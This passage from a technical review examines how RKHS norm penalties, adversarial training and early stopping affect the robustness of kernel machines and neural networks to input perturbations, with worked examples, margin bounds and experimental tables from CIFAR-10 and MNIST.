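Bietti and colleagues call this adaptive regularisation because it weakens when the classes are easy to separate. It can also let the norm grow without limit. If every example keeps a positive margin under attack, multiplying f by ten multiplies those margins by ten and brings the robust logistic loss closer to zero. In the penalised objective, the norm term would also become ten times larger. The absence of that term may partly explain why the spectral norms rose in their PGD-trained networks.

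### Small perturbations and the loss gradient

For small ε, a first-order expansion removes the search for the worst perturbation:

L(y, f(x + δ)) ≈ L(y, f(x)) + δ·∇ₓL.

The product δ·∇ₓL is largest when δ points along the gradient, where it equals ε‖∇ₓL‖. For pixelwise attacks, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries again replaces its Euclidean length. Adversarial training is therefore approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The usual loss-gradient penalty squares this size, which gives relatively more weight to the examples with the largest gradients.

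By the chain rule, the loss gradient ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction f(x), multiplied by ∇f(x). The loss-gradient penalty therefore also shrinks on examples the network fits well, whereas the output-gradient penalty does not. For the logistic loss, the magnitude of the slope falls from 0.5 at margin 0 to 0.0067 at margin 5.

The approximation fails when the gradient of the loss changes noticeably within distance ε, which can happen even if f is linear. If an example has margin 5 and the attack can lower it by 6, the logistic loss under attack is 1.31. The first-order estimate is 0.047, about 28 times too small, because the loss is nearly flat at margin 5 and steep near zero. Curvature in f causes further errors, as do ReLU units that become active only under the perturbation. Yadav and colleagues require the loss and the kernel to have two continuous derivatives.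 This smoothness, together with a bound on the slope of the loss, limits the neglected second-order term, which shrinks like ε². The Gaussian kernel is smooth enough, but the Laplace kernel is not.

### Adversarial training in feature space

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, keep the attacker in feature space and use the squared error. This loss is not 1-Lipschitz, so ε‖f‖ no longer bounds what an attack adds, but the worst case has an exact formula. A feature perturbation of length at most ε can shift the prediction by any amount up to ε‖f‖ in either direction. The worst shift moves it further from the label, which gives

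max (y − ⟨f, Φ(x) + u⟩)² over ‖u‖ ≤ ε = (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)².

Averaging over the examples and expanding the square produces three terms:

mean squared error + 2ε‖f‖ × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖f‖².

Ridge regression has only the first term and a multiple of ‖f‖². The middle term appears because the norm is inside the square, and it makes the strength of the penalty depend on how well f fits the data.

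In the two-point example at distance 1, ridge regression with λ = 0.01 shrinks the predictions from ±1 to ±0.95, whereas feature-space adversarial training fits ±1 exactly when ε is below 0.44 and returns the zero function when ε is above it. Multiplying the interpolant by t, with t between 0 and 1, gives error 1 − t and norm 2.25t, so the expression inside the square is 1 − t + 2.25εt. This falls as t grows if 2.25ε < 1 and rises if 2.25ε > 1. The solution therefore switches at ε = 1/2.25 = 0.44, which is the interpolant's guaranteed radius. For the pair at distance 0.1, the switch occurs at ε = 0.05.

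The training problem is convex, and Ribeiro and colleagues solve it by repeated kernel ridge regression. After each fit, they give example i the weight 1 + ε‖f‖/|rᵢ|, where rᵢ is its error, and set

λ = ε² + ε × (mean absolute error)/‖f‖.

The procedure then fits the model again, with a small constant to prevent division by zero, and usually converges in a few rounds. By contrast, finding the worst input perturbation for a kernel machine is generally intractable.

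The formula for λ also helps explain their theoretical result. Suppose the labels are y = f*(x) plus noise of standard deviation σ, where f* has norm R, and the kernel satisfies K(x, x) = 1. For ridge regression with λ proportional to σ/(R√n), their bound on the mean squared difference between the fit and f* at the training inputs is of order σR/√n. Choosing λ this way requires knowing the noise level relative to the signal. With λ proportional to 1/√n, the bound becomes (σ² + R²)/√n, which is about 100 times larger when R = 1 and σ = 0.01.

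With ε proportional to 1/√n, feature-space adversarial training reaches a rate of order σR/√n, plus a term that shrinks like R²/n. This choice of ε does not require knowing σ or R, because the ratio of error to norm in the formula for λ estimates σ/R. Both methods can achieve faster rates, but adversarial training then loses this advantage, because ε or λ must fall below a limit that depends on σ/R.

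In simulations, the default ε nearly matched cross-validated ridge regression on a smooth target, a sine wave, but did worse on a square wave. With one of the smoother kernels (Matérn 5/2), ten times more data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 4.3 for ridge regression. On five real regression datasets without attacks, the default scored about the same as ridge regression or slightly better, with one fewer setting to tune.

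Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked the fitted models. The next table shows their results for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight measurements. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse than that.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack of length 0.1 | Attack of 0.1 on each measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
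| Ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space, default ε | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space, each measurement | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Models trained in feature space withstood input attacks better than models trained on input attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The input-trained models may also have been a weak baseline. They scored within 0.05 of ridge regression under every attack on all five datasets, which suggests that their training had little effect. The paper gives two different radii for that training, 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the tables. A larger ε did not always help. On data about crime in US communities, the default setting scored 0.44 under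 the strongest attack, while ε = 0.1 scored only 0.36.

Feature-space training does bound the loss under input attacks, but only for inputs within kernel distance ε. For the Gaussian kernel of width σ, these are the inputs within

σ√(2 ln(2/(2 − ε²))).

The paper's formulas for the Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels have ε where ε² belongs, because the proof leaves out a square root in the kernel distance. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and ε = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.32. Anyone using the published radii as guarantees would overstate the protection.

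In a deep network, the term ε‖f‖ would again need a computable substitute.

### A convex surrogate for input attacks

Yadav and colleagues consider feature-space bounds often too conservative and return to attacks on the input. For two classes, they start from the first-order approximation of the robust loss and add a norm penalty. The resulting objective is not convex, because it multiplies the slope of the loss by the gradient of f, and both depend on f. They therefore replace the slope by its largest possible value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. Against pixelwise attacks, the objective becomes

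Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This is convex, since the gradient at a fixed point is linear in f. The gradient term limits steepness at the training examples, and the norm term limits variation everywhere.

Removing the slope also removes the adaptive effect. At margin 5, the logistic slope is 0.0067, so the surrogate penalises the gradient about 150 times as strongly as the first-order approximation does. The surrogate still does not bound the true robust loss. If an example is at the peak of a Gaussian bump of width 1, the gradient is zero and the surrogate adds no penalty, even though moving the input by one unit lowers f from 1 to 0.61.

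The representer theorem has to be extended to cover gradients. Each partial derivative of f at xᵢ is also an inner product of f with an element of the RKHS, the corresponding derivative of the kernel at xᵢ, so the solution combines the functions K(·, xᵢ) with these derivatives. With n examples of d pixels, it has n(d + 1) coefficients. A thousand images of 28 × 28 pixels require 785,000 coefficients, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary kernel machine.

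The training algorithm stores one perturbation per example. In each round it takes a random batch, updates the coefficients of f, moves each stored perturbation along the current gradient of f and clips it to the range from −ε to ε. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge only for λ > 0. With more than two classes, Yadav and colleagues restrict the form of the solution to reduce the number of coefficients, which makes the problem non-convex again. In their experiments the method made Gaussian kernel classifiers more robust, but on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the resulting classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images was the lowest of all the models.

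### Shifting the whole distribution

An attacker might also change the distribution the inputs come from. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within some distance of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) measures this distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the average feature vectors μ_P and μ_Q of distributions P and Q.

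Let ℓ(x) be the loss of the model at input x, regarded as a function of x, and suppose ℓ belongs to the RKHS. Its expected value under Q is then ⟨ℓ, μ_Q⟩, and for every Q within distance ε of P the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

expected loss under Q ≤ expected loss under P + ε‖ℓ‖.

If the attacker could choose any vector within ε of μ_P, the bound would be exact. But some of these vectors are not the average features of any distribution, so guarding against the shift is only approximately the same as penalising the norm.

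The attacker can concentrate this budget on a few examples, as with Xu and colleagues' shared budget. With a Gaussian kernel, two feature vectors are never more than √2 apart, so a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker move 3.5% of the data anywhere. Staib and Jegelka assume a target function h that gives the correct label wherever an input lands, whereas an adversarial example keeps the label of the original input.

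The penalty also falls on the norm of the loss instead of the norm of the model. The squared-error loss, ℓ = (f − h)², may lie outside the RKHS that contains f and h. For Gaussian kernels, Staib and Jegelka prove that the product of two functions from the space of width σ lies in the space of width σ/√2, with a norm no larger than the product of their norms. So ‖ℓ‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖² ≤ (‖f‖ + ‖h‖)², with ‖ℓ‖ measured in the narrower kernel's space. Penalising ‖f‖ therefore limits the damage from a shift, but less directly than one might expect from the inequality for input attacks. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2020) extends protection against kernel-based shifts to problems whose models need not be kernel machines.

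The penalty depends on the distance used to compare distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another, and guarding against small Wasserstein shifts leads to penalties on the loss gradient. Staib and Jegelka point out that those penalties generally match the worst case only as ε approaches zero, while their own inequality holds for every ε. The Wasserstein radius needed to include the true data distribution also shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for n samples of dimension d. Halving that radius for ten-dimensional inputs takes about a thousand times as much data, whereas four times as much is enough to halve the maximum mean discrepancy radius in any dimension.

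## What a small norm guarantees on new data under attack

The guaranteed radius applies to a single input whose correct label is already known. Robustness on new inputs is measured by how often an attacker would succeed on examples drawn from the same source as the training set. A small RKHS norm limits this rate, but the limit is weak for image-sized problems. A model that fits every noisy label exactly can lose the protection altogether.

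### The adversarial margin bound

Take a binary classifier f with labels y = ±1. Its expected adversarial error is the probability that a new example (x, y) has some perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and y f(x + δ) < 0. Bietti and colleagues bound this probability using quantities measured on the n training examples. With high probability over the draw of the training set, every f in the RKHS and every γ > 0 satisfy

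adversarial error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖) + C‖f‖B̄/(γ√n).

Here B̄ = √((1/n) Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)) is the root mean square length of the training feature vectors, and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. When ε = 0, this is the standard margin bound for kernel classifiers, so the attack changes the bound only by raising the margin a training example needs.

We can choose γ after training. A larger γ shrinks the second term, but more training examples then count as errors. If we write γ = m‖f‖, the first term becomes the share of training examples whose guaranteed radius is below m + 2ε, and the second becomes CB̄/(m√n). Rescaling f therefore changes the bound only through the logarithms.

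The proof considers only functions with ‖f‖ ≤ Λ, for a fixed number Λ. Since Φ is non-expansive, a perturbation of length ε lowers the margin of such a function by at most Λε. An attack can therefore succeed only if the original margin is below Λε, so bounding the probability of drawing such an example also bounds the probability of a successful attack.

The second step relates that probability to the training set. Replace the count of small margins with a ramp, a loss that equals 1 for margins below Λε and falls in a straight line to 0 at Λε + γ. The difference between the average ramp loss on new data and on the training data depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions of norm at most Λ can match random signs sᵢ = ±1 on the training inputs. By the reproducing property,

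(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ) = (1/n) ⟨f, Σᵢ sᵢΦ(xᵢ)⟩ ≤ (Λ/n) ‖Σᵢ sᵢΦ(xᵢ)‖.

The cross terms cancel on average because the signs are random, so the expected squared length of the sum is Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = nB̄². The complexity is therefore at most ΛB̄/√n, and multiplying by the ramp's slope 1/γ gives the second term of the bound.

So far Λ had to be fixed before seeing the data, but the norm of a trained function is known only afterwards. Bietti and colleagues therefore apply the argument to every power of two, both for Λ and for γ, and give each combination a share of the allowed failure probability. A trained function uses the first Λ that is at least as large as its norm. This can be almost 2‖f‖, which explains the factor 2 in the threshold. Anyone who limits the norm to a fixed Λ during training can use Λε instead. (The shares in the published proof add up to about 2.9 times the allowed failure probability,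 but correcting this only changes a constant inside a logarithm.)

With the multilayer kernel, the bound again covers only smoothed networks. It also assumes Euclidean attacks, and Bietti and colleagues describe a pixelwise version only for linear models. Other groups derived similar bounds for fully connected networks at about the same time. Their proofs rely on the complexity of a class of functions modified to include the attack, whereas the proof by Bietti and colleagues needs only the complexity of the original class.

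### A numerical example

Suppose ‖f‖ = 5, B̄ = 25 and γ = 1. A value of 25 is realistic for small colour photographs. The multilayer feature map never makes an image longer, and a 32 × 32 colour image has length 25 if its values have a root mean square of 0.45. Ignoring C, the second term is

5 × 25/√50,000 ≈ 0.56 with 50,000 training examples, and 5 × 25/√1,000 ≈ 4.0 with 1,000.

An error rate never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless with 1,000 examples, the small-data setting in which regularisation is supposed to help most.

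Constants in the bound raise this term from 0.56 to about 1.8, because rounding the norm up to a power of two replaces 5 with 8 and the standard ramp loss argument adds another factor of 2. With γ = 1, the bound is therefore useless even with 50,000 examples. Choosing γ = 8 reduces the term to 0.22, but every training example with a margin below 8 + 8ε then counts as an error. At ε = 0.5, an example needs a margin of at least 12, which corresponds to a guaranteed radius of 2.4.

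The distance between classes limits how large these radii can be. If two training examples with opposite labels are a distance D apart, they cannot both have a guaranteed radius above D/2. So the bound is informative only if the classes are well separated in Euclidean distance, or if there are very many examples.

### Why a lower bound on the norm is not enough

Both terms on the right-hand side grow with ‖f‖, so the norm can safely be replaced by an upper bound, which gives a weaker result, but not by a lower bound. Suppose the largest change in output that a search finds is 5, but the true norm is 50. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the correct threshold for the margin is 11, and the second term for 50,000 examples is 5.6. Using 5 instead gives a threshold of 2 and a second term of 0.56. Both errors make the classifier look safer than the theorem guarantees.

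The Lipschitz constant is enough for the step that removes the attacker, but the second step needs the RKHS norm. The set of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant is far larger than a ball in the RKHS, and its Rademacher complexity on a d-dimensional cube shrinks only like n^(−1/d). With 3,072 pixel values, no realistic amount of data would reduce this complexity noticeably.

Bietti and colleagues call the guarantee most useful when training controls both lower and upper bounds on the norm. In their plots of margin distributions, they divide the margins by ‖f‖_δ, the largest output change found, so the curves can help compare penalty strengths but do not certify an error rate.

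### What noisy labels do to the norm

When labels are noisy, even the minimum-norm interpolant has a large norm. This makes it less attractive if a small norm relative to the margins is what matters, although it gives every training example a margin of exactly 1.

Suppose the labels contain independent noise of variance σ². The mean of ‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y over the noise is then at least σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues of K⁻¹. The eigenvalues of K add up to nB̄², so those of K⁻¹ add up to at least n/B̄². The mean of ‖f‖² is therefore at least σ²n/B̄², and the root mean square of ‖f‖B̄/√n is at least σ.

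If 10% of binary labels are flipped at random, σ = 2√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. For γ ≤ 1, the second term of the margin bound is then at least about 0.6, ignoring constants, for any kernel and any number of examples. For γ > 1, every training example counts as an error. The upper bound is therefore useless, but this alone does not prove that the interpolant is fragile. Results for regression do prove fragility under certain conditions.

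### The best achievable risk, and early stopping

Hou and colleagues study regression with labels Y = f*(X) + ξ, where f* is the true function and ξ is noise. They measure an estimate f̂ by its adversarial risk, the expected value of

max |f̂(x′) − f*(X)|² over all x′ within distance r of X.

The attacker moves the input, but the correct answer stays at f*(X). A minimax rate describes how the smallest achievable risk depends on n and r when one judges each method by its worst f* in a given class. For functions in a Sobolev space of order s with norm below a fixed limit, on a d-dimensional cube, Hou and colleagues show that this rate is

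r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first part remains even if f* is known perfectly, because f* itself changes between X and x′. The second part is the usual error from learning from n noisy examples. For d = 1 and s = 1, the rate is r² + n^(−2/3). With 1,000 examples and r = 0.1, both parts are 0.01 (ignoring constants), and more data can reduce only the second.

When s > d/2, kernel ridge regression reaches this rate if a final step replaces the fitted function with the closest function whose norm is within an explicit limit. A very wide ReLU network trained by gradient descent in the NTK regime also reaches it if training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). Stopping at this time keeps the expected squared norm bounded as n grows.

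At time t, the predictions at the training inputs are (I − exp(−tK/n))y, so training has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−tμ/n) of the labels along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ. Stopping limits the norm because directions with small μ, which add a lot to it, take longer to fit than directions with large μ, which add little.

In a small example, two inputs lie 0.1 apart and the kernel is Gaussian with width 1. The true value at both inputs is 1, but noise has changed the labels to 1.5 and 0.5. The kernel matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.995 for the average of the labels and 0.005 for their difference, so training fits the average 400 times faster.

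| Training time | Predictions | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.11 and 0.89 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 and 0.54 | 9.2 |
| No stopping | 1.5 and 0.5 | 10.1 |

At time 10, the gradient descent fit has nearly recovered the true value, and its norm is a tenth of the interpolant's. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t gives almost the same result. At λ = 0.1 it fits 2.4% of the difference between the labels, compared with 2.5% for gradient descent at time 10.

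Bounding the norm is enough to limit adversarial risk, even though the feature map of the ReLU NTK is not Lipschitz. For any one input, a norm limit allows the prediction to change by an amount of order √r, or r when squared. But adversarial risk is an average over inputs, and a function with a bounded norm can be that steep only in a few places. Hou and colleagues prove that, for Sobolev functions with s ≥ 1 and s > d/2, the average squared change is at most a constant times r²‖f‖². This protection holds on average, so particular inputs may remain much easier to attack.

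### Noisy labels within the attacker's reach

Training a network in the NTK regime until it fits every label produces the minimum-norm interpolant. Hou and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, this interpolant's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(n·rᵈ), provided n·rᵈ grows without limit.

About n·rᵈ training inputs, up to a constant, lie within distance r of a typical new input. The attacker can move to any of them, and at each one the interpolant reproduces the label, including its noise. The attacker does best by choosing the one with the largest noise. More data makes the attack stronger because it puts more training inputs within reach. On the interval [0, 1] with 1,000 evenly spread examples and r = 0.05, about 100 are within reach, and the largest noise among them is typically 2.7σ. With 100,000 examples, 10,000 are within reach and the largest noise is about 4.0σ,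 so the squared error rises from about 7σ² to 16σ².

This argument never uses the fact that the interpolant has minimum norm. It applies to any function that fits all the labels, so choosing a different kernel or a different norm does not help. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove the general version. (Both also worked on the NTK paper, so the two results are not independent of each other.) They assume a Hölder-smooth truth, a condition on how fast its derivatives can change, and consider every method whose predictions are within a tolerance η of all the training labels. Compared with the minimax rate for unrestricted methods, the best achievable risk has one extra term, the average over new inputs of

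the largest value of max(0, |ξᵢ| − η)² among the training examples within reach.

Peng and Yang also show that some methods attain this risk, so the extra term is exactly the risk that close fitting adds. With η = 2σ and 100 examples within reach, the largest excess falls from 2.7σ to about 0.7σ, and the term falls from roughly 7σ² to 0.5σ². The optimal rate returns once η exceeds nearly all of the noise. A model that stops just short of an exact fit therefore still misses the optimal rate if its training errors are much smaller than the noise and many examples are within reach.

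Without an attack, exact fitting need not slow the rate of convergence. An interpolant can follow the true function almost everywhere and jump to each noisy label in a spike so narrow that a random test input almost never lands on it. In 2023, Haas and colleagues designed a kernel with this behaviour by adding a very narrow bump to an ordinary kernel. In the version that Hou and colleagues analyse, the bump is one millionth wide for 100 examples in one input dimension. The interpolant's standard error goes to zero as data accumulate, but an attacker can aim for the spikes, and the adversarial risk still grows like log(n·rᵈ).

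Hou and colleagues extend both lower bounds to training that stops at a finite time later than n^(6/d + 1). For one dimension and 1,000 examples, this threshold is 10²¹, whereas the optimal stopping time for s = 1 is about 100. The theorems do not cover stopping times between these two values.

### Few dimensions and many

The experiments fill part of that gap. Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK predictor over training time on three regression problems: a noisy sine wave in one dimension, a similar function of five inputs, and a medical dataset used to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. They used attack radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the risk fell and then rose. In one dimension it rose steeply, and on the other two problems it levelled off above the minimum. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, behaved the same way and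 developed sharp peaks at the noisy training points.

Hou and colleagues' reading of all these curves as support for their lower bound is doubtful beyond one dimension. With 400 uniformly drawn examples in five dimensions and r = 0.05, the expected number of training inputs within the attacker's reach is about 0.0007. The attacker almost never reaches a noisy label, so the rise must have another cause. Ordinary overfitting is a likely one, since the curves without an attack rise too.

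They also tried a remedy that averages predictions without changing the trained model. It evaluates the model at many randomly perturbed copies of the input, discards the most extreme predictions and averages the rest. This kept the risk stable on the one-dimensional problem for up to a million training steps but worked poorly on the other two.

For images, the condition that n·rᵈ be large cannot be met in practice. With d = 3,072 and r = 0.5, n·rᵈ exceeds 1 only when n is above 10⁹²⁵. A ball in that many dimensions needs a radius of about 13 to match the volume of the unit cube, and a perturbation that large would make an image unrecognisable. When few examples are within the attack's reach, Peng and Yang's extra term is roughly σ² times the expected number of such examples, which is practically zero here. Real images lie close to a much smaller set than the whole cube, so their effective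 dimension may be far lower than 3,072. But both papers assume that inputs spread over the entire cube, and Hou and colleagues leave the case of growing d open.

### Interpolation without noise

In high dimensions, exact fitting can make a model generalize less robustly even when the labels are perfect. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, analyse linear regression with labels y = w*ᵀx, where ‖w*‖ = 1 and the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians. The number of dimensions d and the number of examples n grow together with a fixed ratio d/n. An attack of length ε can move x only at right angles to w*, so it never changes the correct label.

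When d exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the data, and the one with the smallest norm is the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs. For d = 2n, this projection is half of w* plus a component of length 0.5 at right angles to w*. The missing half of w* and the perpendicular component each add 0.25 to the standard risk, which is the expected squared error without an attack. The attacker can exploit only the perpendicular component, by moving x along it.

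A small ridge penalty shortens the unwanted component but also loses a little more of w*. To first order, these two changes cancel in the standard risk. The robust risk, which is the expected squared error under the worst allowed perturbation, gives the unwanted component extra weight, so a small positive penalty always lowers this risk. For d = 2n and ε = 0.4, the formula from Donhauser and colleagues gives a robust risk of 0.766 for the interpolant and 0.746 for λ = 0.2, while the standard risk rises from 0.500 to 0.517.

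That gain is modest, and it becomes less appealing with more dimensions. For d = 8n, the interpolant's robust risk is 1.09, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. The best ridge penalty lowers the risk to about 0.999 by shrinking the prediction almost to zero. In this regime, the smallest norm that fits the data is too large, but reducing it with a penalty leaves a predictor that is barely better than always predicting zero.

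Donhauser and colleagues find a similar effect in classification. When they add a norm penalty to logistic regression trained adversarially against pixelwise attacks, the resulting classifier has lower robust error than the one that separates all perturbed training examples with the largest margin. They also train small networks to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart after removing ambiguous images, and find that stopping early gives higher robust accuracy than training to convergence.

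### Overfitting in adversarial training

Zhang and Li (2023) show in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* that adversarial training can make fragile solutions worse if the norm penalty is too weak. They add λ‖f‖² to the adversarial squared error and let both λ and the attack size ε go to zero with the dataset fixed.

Once f fits the labels, the attack adds about ε²‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² to the loss of example i, so the solution depends on the ratio of λ to ε². If λ is much smaller than ε², the solution approaches the smallest-norm function that fits all the labels and has zero gradient at every training input. This function must therefore be steeper between the training inputs.

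The effect can be large, for example with two points 0.1 apart labelled +1 and −1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the ordinary interpolant has norm 20 and a slope of about 20 at the midpoint. Requiring zero gradient at both points raises the midpoint slope to 30 and the norm to about 9,800. The function then reaches about ±4,600 less than two units away from the pair.

Zhang and Li prove the general pattern for two nearby points when the true function is linear. On the segment between the points, adversarial training with λ far below ε² gives a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger error than standard interpolation. With a suitable λ of order ε², both are smaller than for standard interpolation. If λ is much larger than ε² but still small compared with ε, adversarial training makes almost no difference. They prove a similar ranking for a quadratic kernel with orthogonal inputs. For general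 kernels, they prove only that too little regularisation increases the Lipschitz constant.

Their experiments agree in part. On synthetic data they trained on randomly perturbed copies of each input, which has nearly the same limit as adversarial training for small Euclidean perturbations. The error was lowest at a λ of order ε². On handwritten digits, with 100 training images per pair of classes, the results for telling 1 from 6 were:

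| Training | Test error (mean squared) | Largest gradient at test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed copies, λ = 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.069 | 3.7 |
| Perturbed copies, λ = 10⁻¹¹ | 0.061 | 3.5 |
| Perturbed copies, λ = 10⁻⁷ | 0.089 | 5.2 |
| No perturbed copies, λ = 10⁻¹¹ | 0.089 | 5.2 |

An intermediate penalty was best, as predicted. But even the weakest penalty did better than standard training, which contradicts the theory. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems caused this. For the other two pairs of digits they report, the weakest penalty was within 1% of the best on both measures. They tested adversarial training only on synthetic data, where they used early stopping instead of the penalty.

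The theory also requires a differentiable feature map with a bounded second-order error. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, but the ReLU NTK does not. Zhang and Li use the link between wide networks and the NTK to motivate their analysis, but their theory applies to smooth kernels, and its extension to ReLU networks remains a conjecture.

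## Results on small training sets

The adversarial margin bound is uninformative with 1,000 examples, so the case for norm penalties on small datasets depends on experiments. Bietti and colleagues ran the main experiments in 2019 on colour photographs, handwritten digits and protein sequences, and their best penalties beat weight decay on all three. Later benchmarks suggest that a carefully tuned ordinary network can do as well.

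### Colour photographs

In the first experiments, Bietti and colleagues trained VGG-11, a plain convolutional network with 11 layers, and ResNet-18 on 1,000 or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 500 epochs, with or without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images). For each method, they tried several penalty strengths and learning rates and kept the combination that scored best on 10,000 further labelled images. They left out batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each layer's outputs using the mean and variance of the current mini-batch, because it might interact with the spectral norms.

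The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without and then with augmentation. "Projection" means truncating the singular values of each weight matrix.

| Method | VGG-11, 1,000 images | ResNet-18, 1,000 images | VGG-11, 5,000 images | ResNet-18, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 43.95 / 51.32 | 37.09 / 44.85 | 58.56 / 72.80 | 53.33 / 73.06 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 44.40 / 51.25 | 41.87 / 45.80 | 58.98 / 73.18 | 55.92 / 72.53 |
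| Projection | 46.70 / 54.14 | 37.28 / 47.12 | 63.81 / 75.14 | 55.60 / 76.23 |
| Perturbation penalty | 45.07 / 51.41 | 43.72 / 48.73 | 61.45 / 72.98 | 56.50 / 72.78 |
| Output-gradient penalty | 46.37 / 54.80 | 44.97 / 48.99 | 60.17 / 73.90 | 57.92 / 73.83 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 43.88 / 55.19 | 44.65 / 49.30 | 59.20 / 75.38 | 55.36 / 75.22 |
| PGD + projection | 46.66 / 54.19 | 41.25 / 47.47 | 64.50 / 74.61 | 57.43 / 77.19 |
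| Perturbation penalty + projection | 46.72 / 54.02 | 43.56 / 48.12 | 64.33 / 74.55 | 59.03 / 75.64 |
| Output-gradient penalty + projection | 46.80 / 55.24 | 44.92 / 49.06 | 63.74 / 72.31 | 57.56 / 72.24 |
| Loss-gradient penalty + projection | 46.88 / 55.32 | 42.78 / 48.73 | 63.54 / 75.11 | 57.09 / 77.73 |

Without augmentation, the best method for VGG-11 beats weight decay by 3 points with 1,000 images and by 6 points with 5,000, so the benefit does not shrink as the training set grows. For ResNet-18 the gains are 8 and 6 points. The two architectures benefit from different methods. Projection accounts for most of the gain on VGG-11, but on ResNet-18 with 1,000 images it adds almost nothing, and the gradient penalties do much better.

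The accuracies of five methods are within 0.22 points of each other on VGG-11 with 1,000 training images and no augmentation. Accuracy measured on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of about half a point, so the order of these methods means little.

Augmentation often helps more than any penalty. For VGG-11 trained with weight decay, it raises accuracy by 7 points with 1,000 images and by 14 with 5,000. The benefits are partly additive, since the best penalty still beats weight decay by 2.6 to 4.7 points when both are used with augmentation.

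Augmentation also reverses the order of the two gradient penalties. The output-gradient penalty scores higher than the loss-gradient penalty in all four columns without augmentation, but lower in all four with it. Bietti and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the problem easier, which favours a penalty that weakens on well-fitted examples. Another possible reason is that a network can fit 1,000 fixed images almost perfectly, after which the loss gradient and its penalty nearly vanish. Random crops keep producing images the network does not yet fit, so the penalty stays active.

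One combination, the output-gradient penalty plus projection, scored below weight decay on both architectures with 5,000 images and augmentation. The search grid may explain this, because the smallest penalty weight tried in the combination was 0.001, compared with 0.00003 for the penalty alone. With a negligible penalty weight, the combination should have done about as well as projection alone.

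### Ten new subsets

Bietti and colleagues repeated several comparisons on ten new random subsets to check that the results did not depend on a lucky choice of training images. They kept the penalty strengths from the original subset but chose the learning rate again each time. They then used paired t-tests to compare two methods at a time, subset by subset.

The output-gradient penalty beat weight decay at the 5% significance level in all eight settings (two architectures, two training-set sizes, with and without augmentation). Projection and the loss-gradient penalty each did so in six. The output-gradient penalty was also significantly better than the loss-gradient penalty in all four settings without augmentation, but significantly worse in three of the four with it.

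Support for combining upper and lower bounds is weaker. Adding projection to a gradient penalty significantly improved results in only six of sixteen comparisons. Two of those six used 1,000 images, and their p-values of about 0.01 would not be significant after a standard correction for the more than 50 tests performed. Bietti and colleagues did not test the combinations against projection alone. On VGG-11 without augmentation, projection alone comes within 0.2 points of the best combination with 1,000 images and within 0.7 points with 5,000, so the lower-bound penalty may contribute little there.

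### Handwritten digits

The second set of experiments used a five-layer network trained on 300 or 1,000 digits from the MNIST dataset. A generator called Infinite MNIST supplied slightly deformed versions of each digit, which can be added to the training set as augmentation or used in the deformation penalty.

| Method | Accuracy with 300 digits (%) | Accuracy with 1,000 digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
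| Weight decay | 89.32 | 94.08 |
| Projection | 90.69 | 95.01 |
| Weight decay + augmentation | 92.41 | 95.64 |
| Perturbation penalty | 94.17 | 96.99 |
| Deformation penalty | 94.42 | 97.13 |
| Deformation + perturbation penalties | 95.23 | 97.66 |
| Deformation + perturbation penalties + augmentation | 95.53 | 97.56 |

With 300 digits, the two penalties together cut the error rate from 10.7% to 4.8%. The perturbation penalty alone beat augmentation, even though it uses no information about how digits deform. But on CIFAR-10, augmentation with weight decay beat the perturbation penalty without augmentation in every setting.

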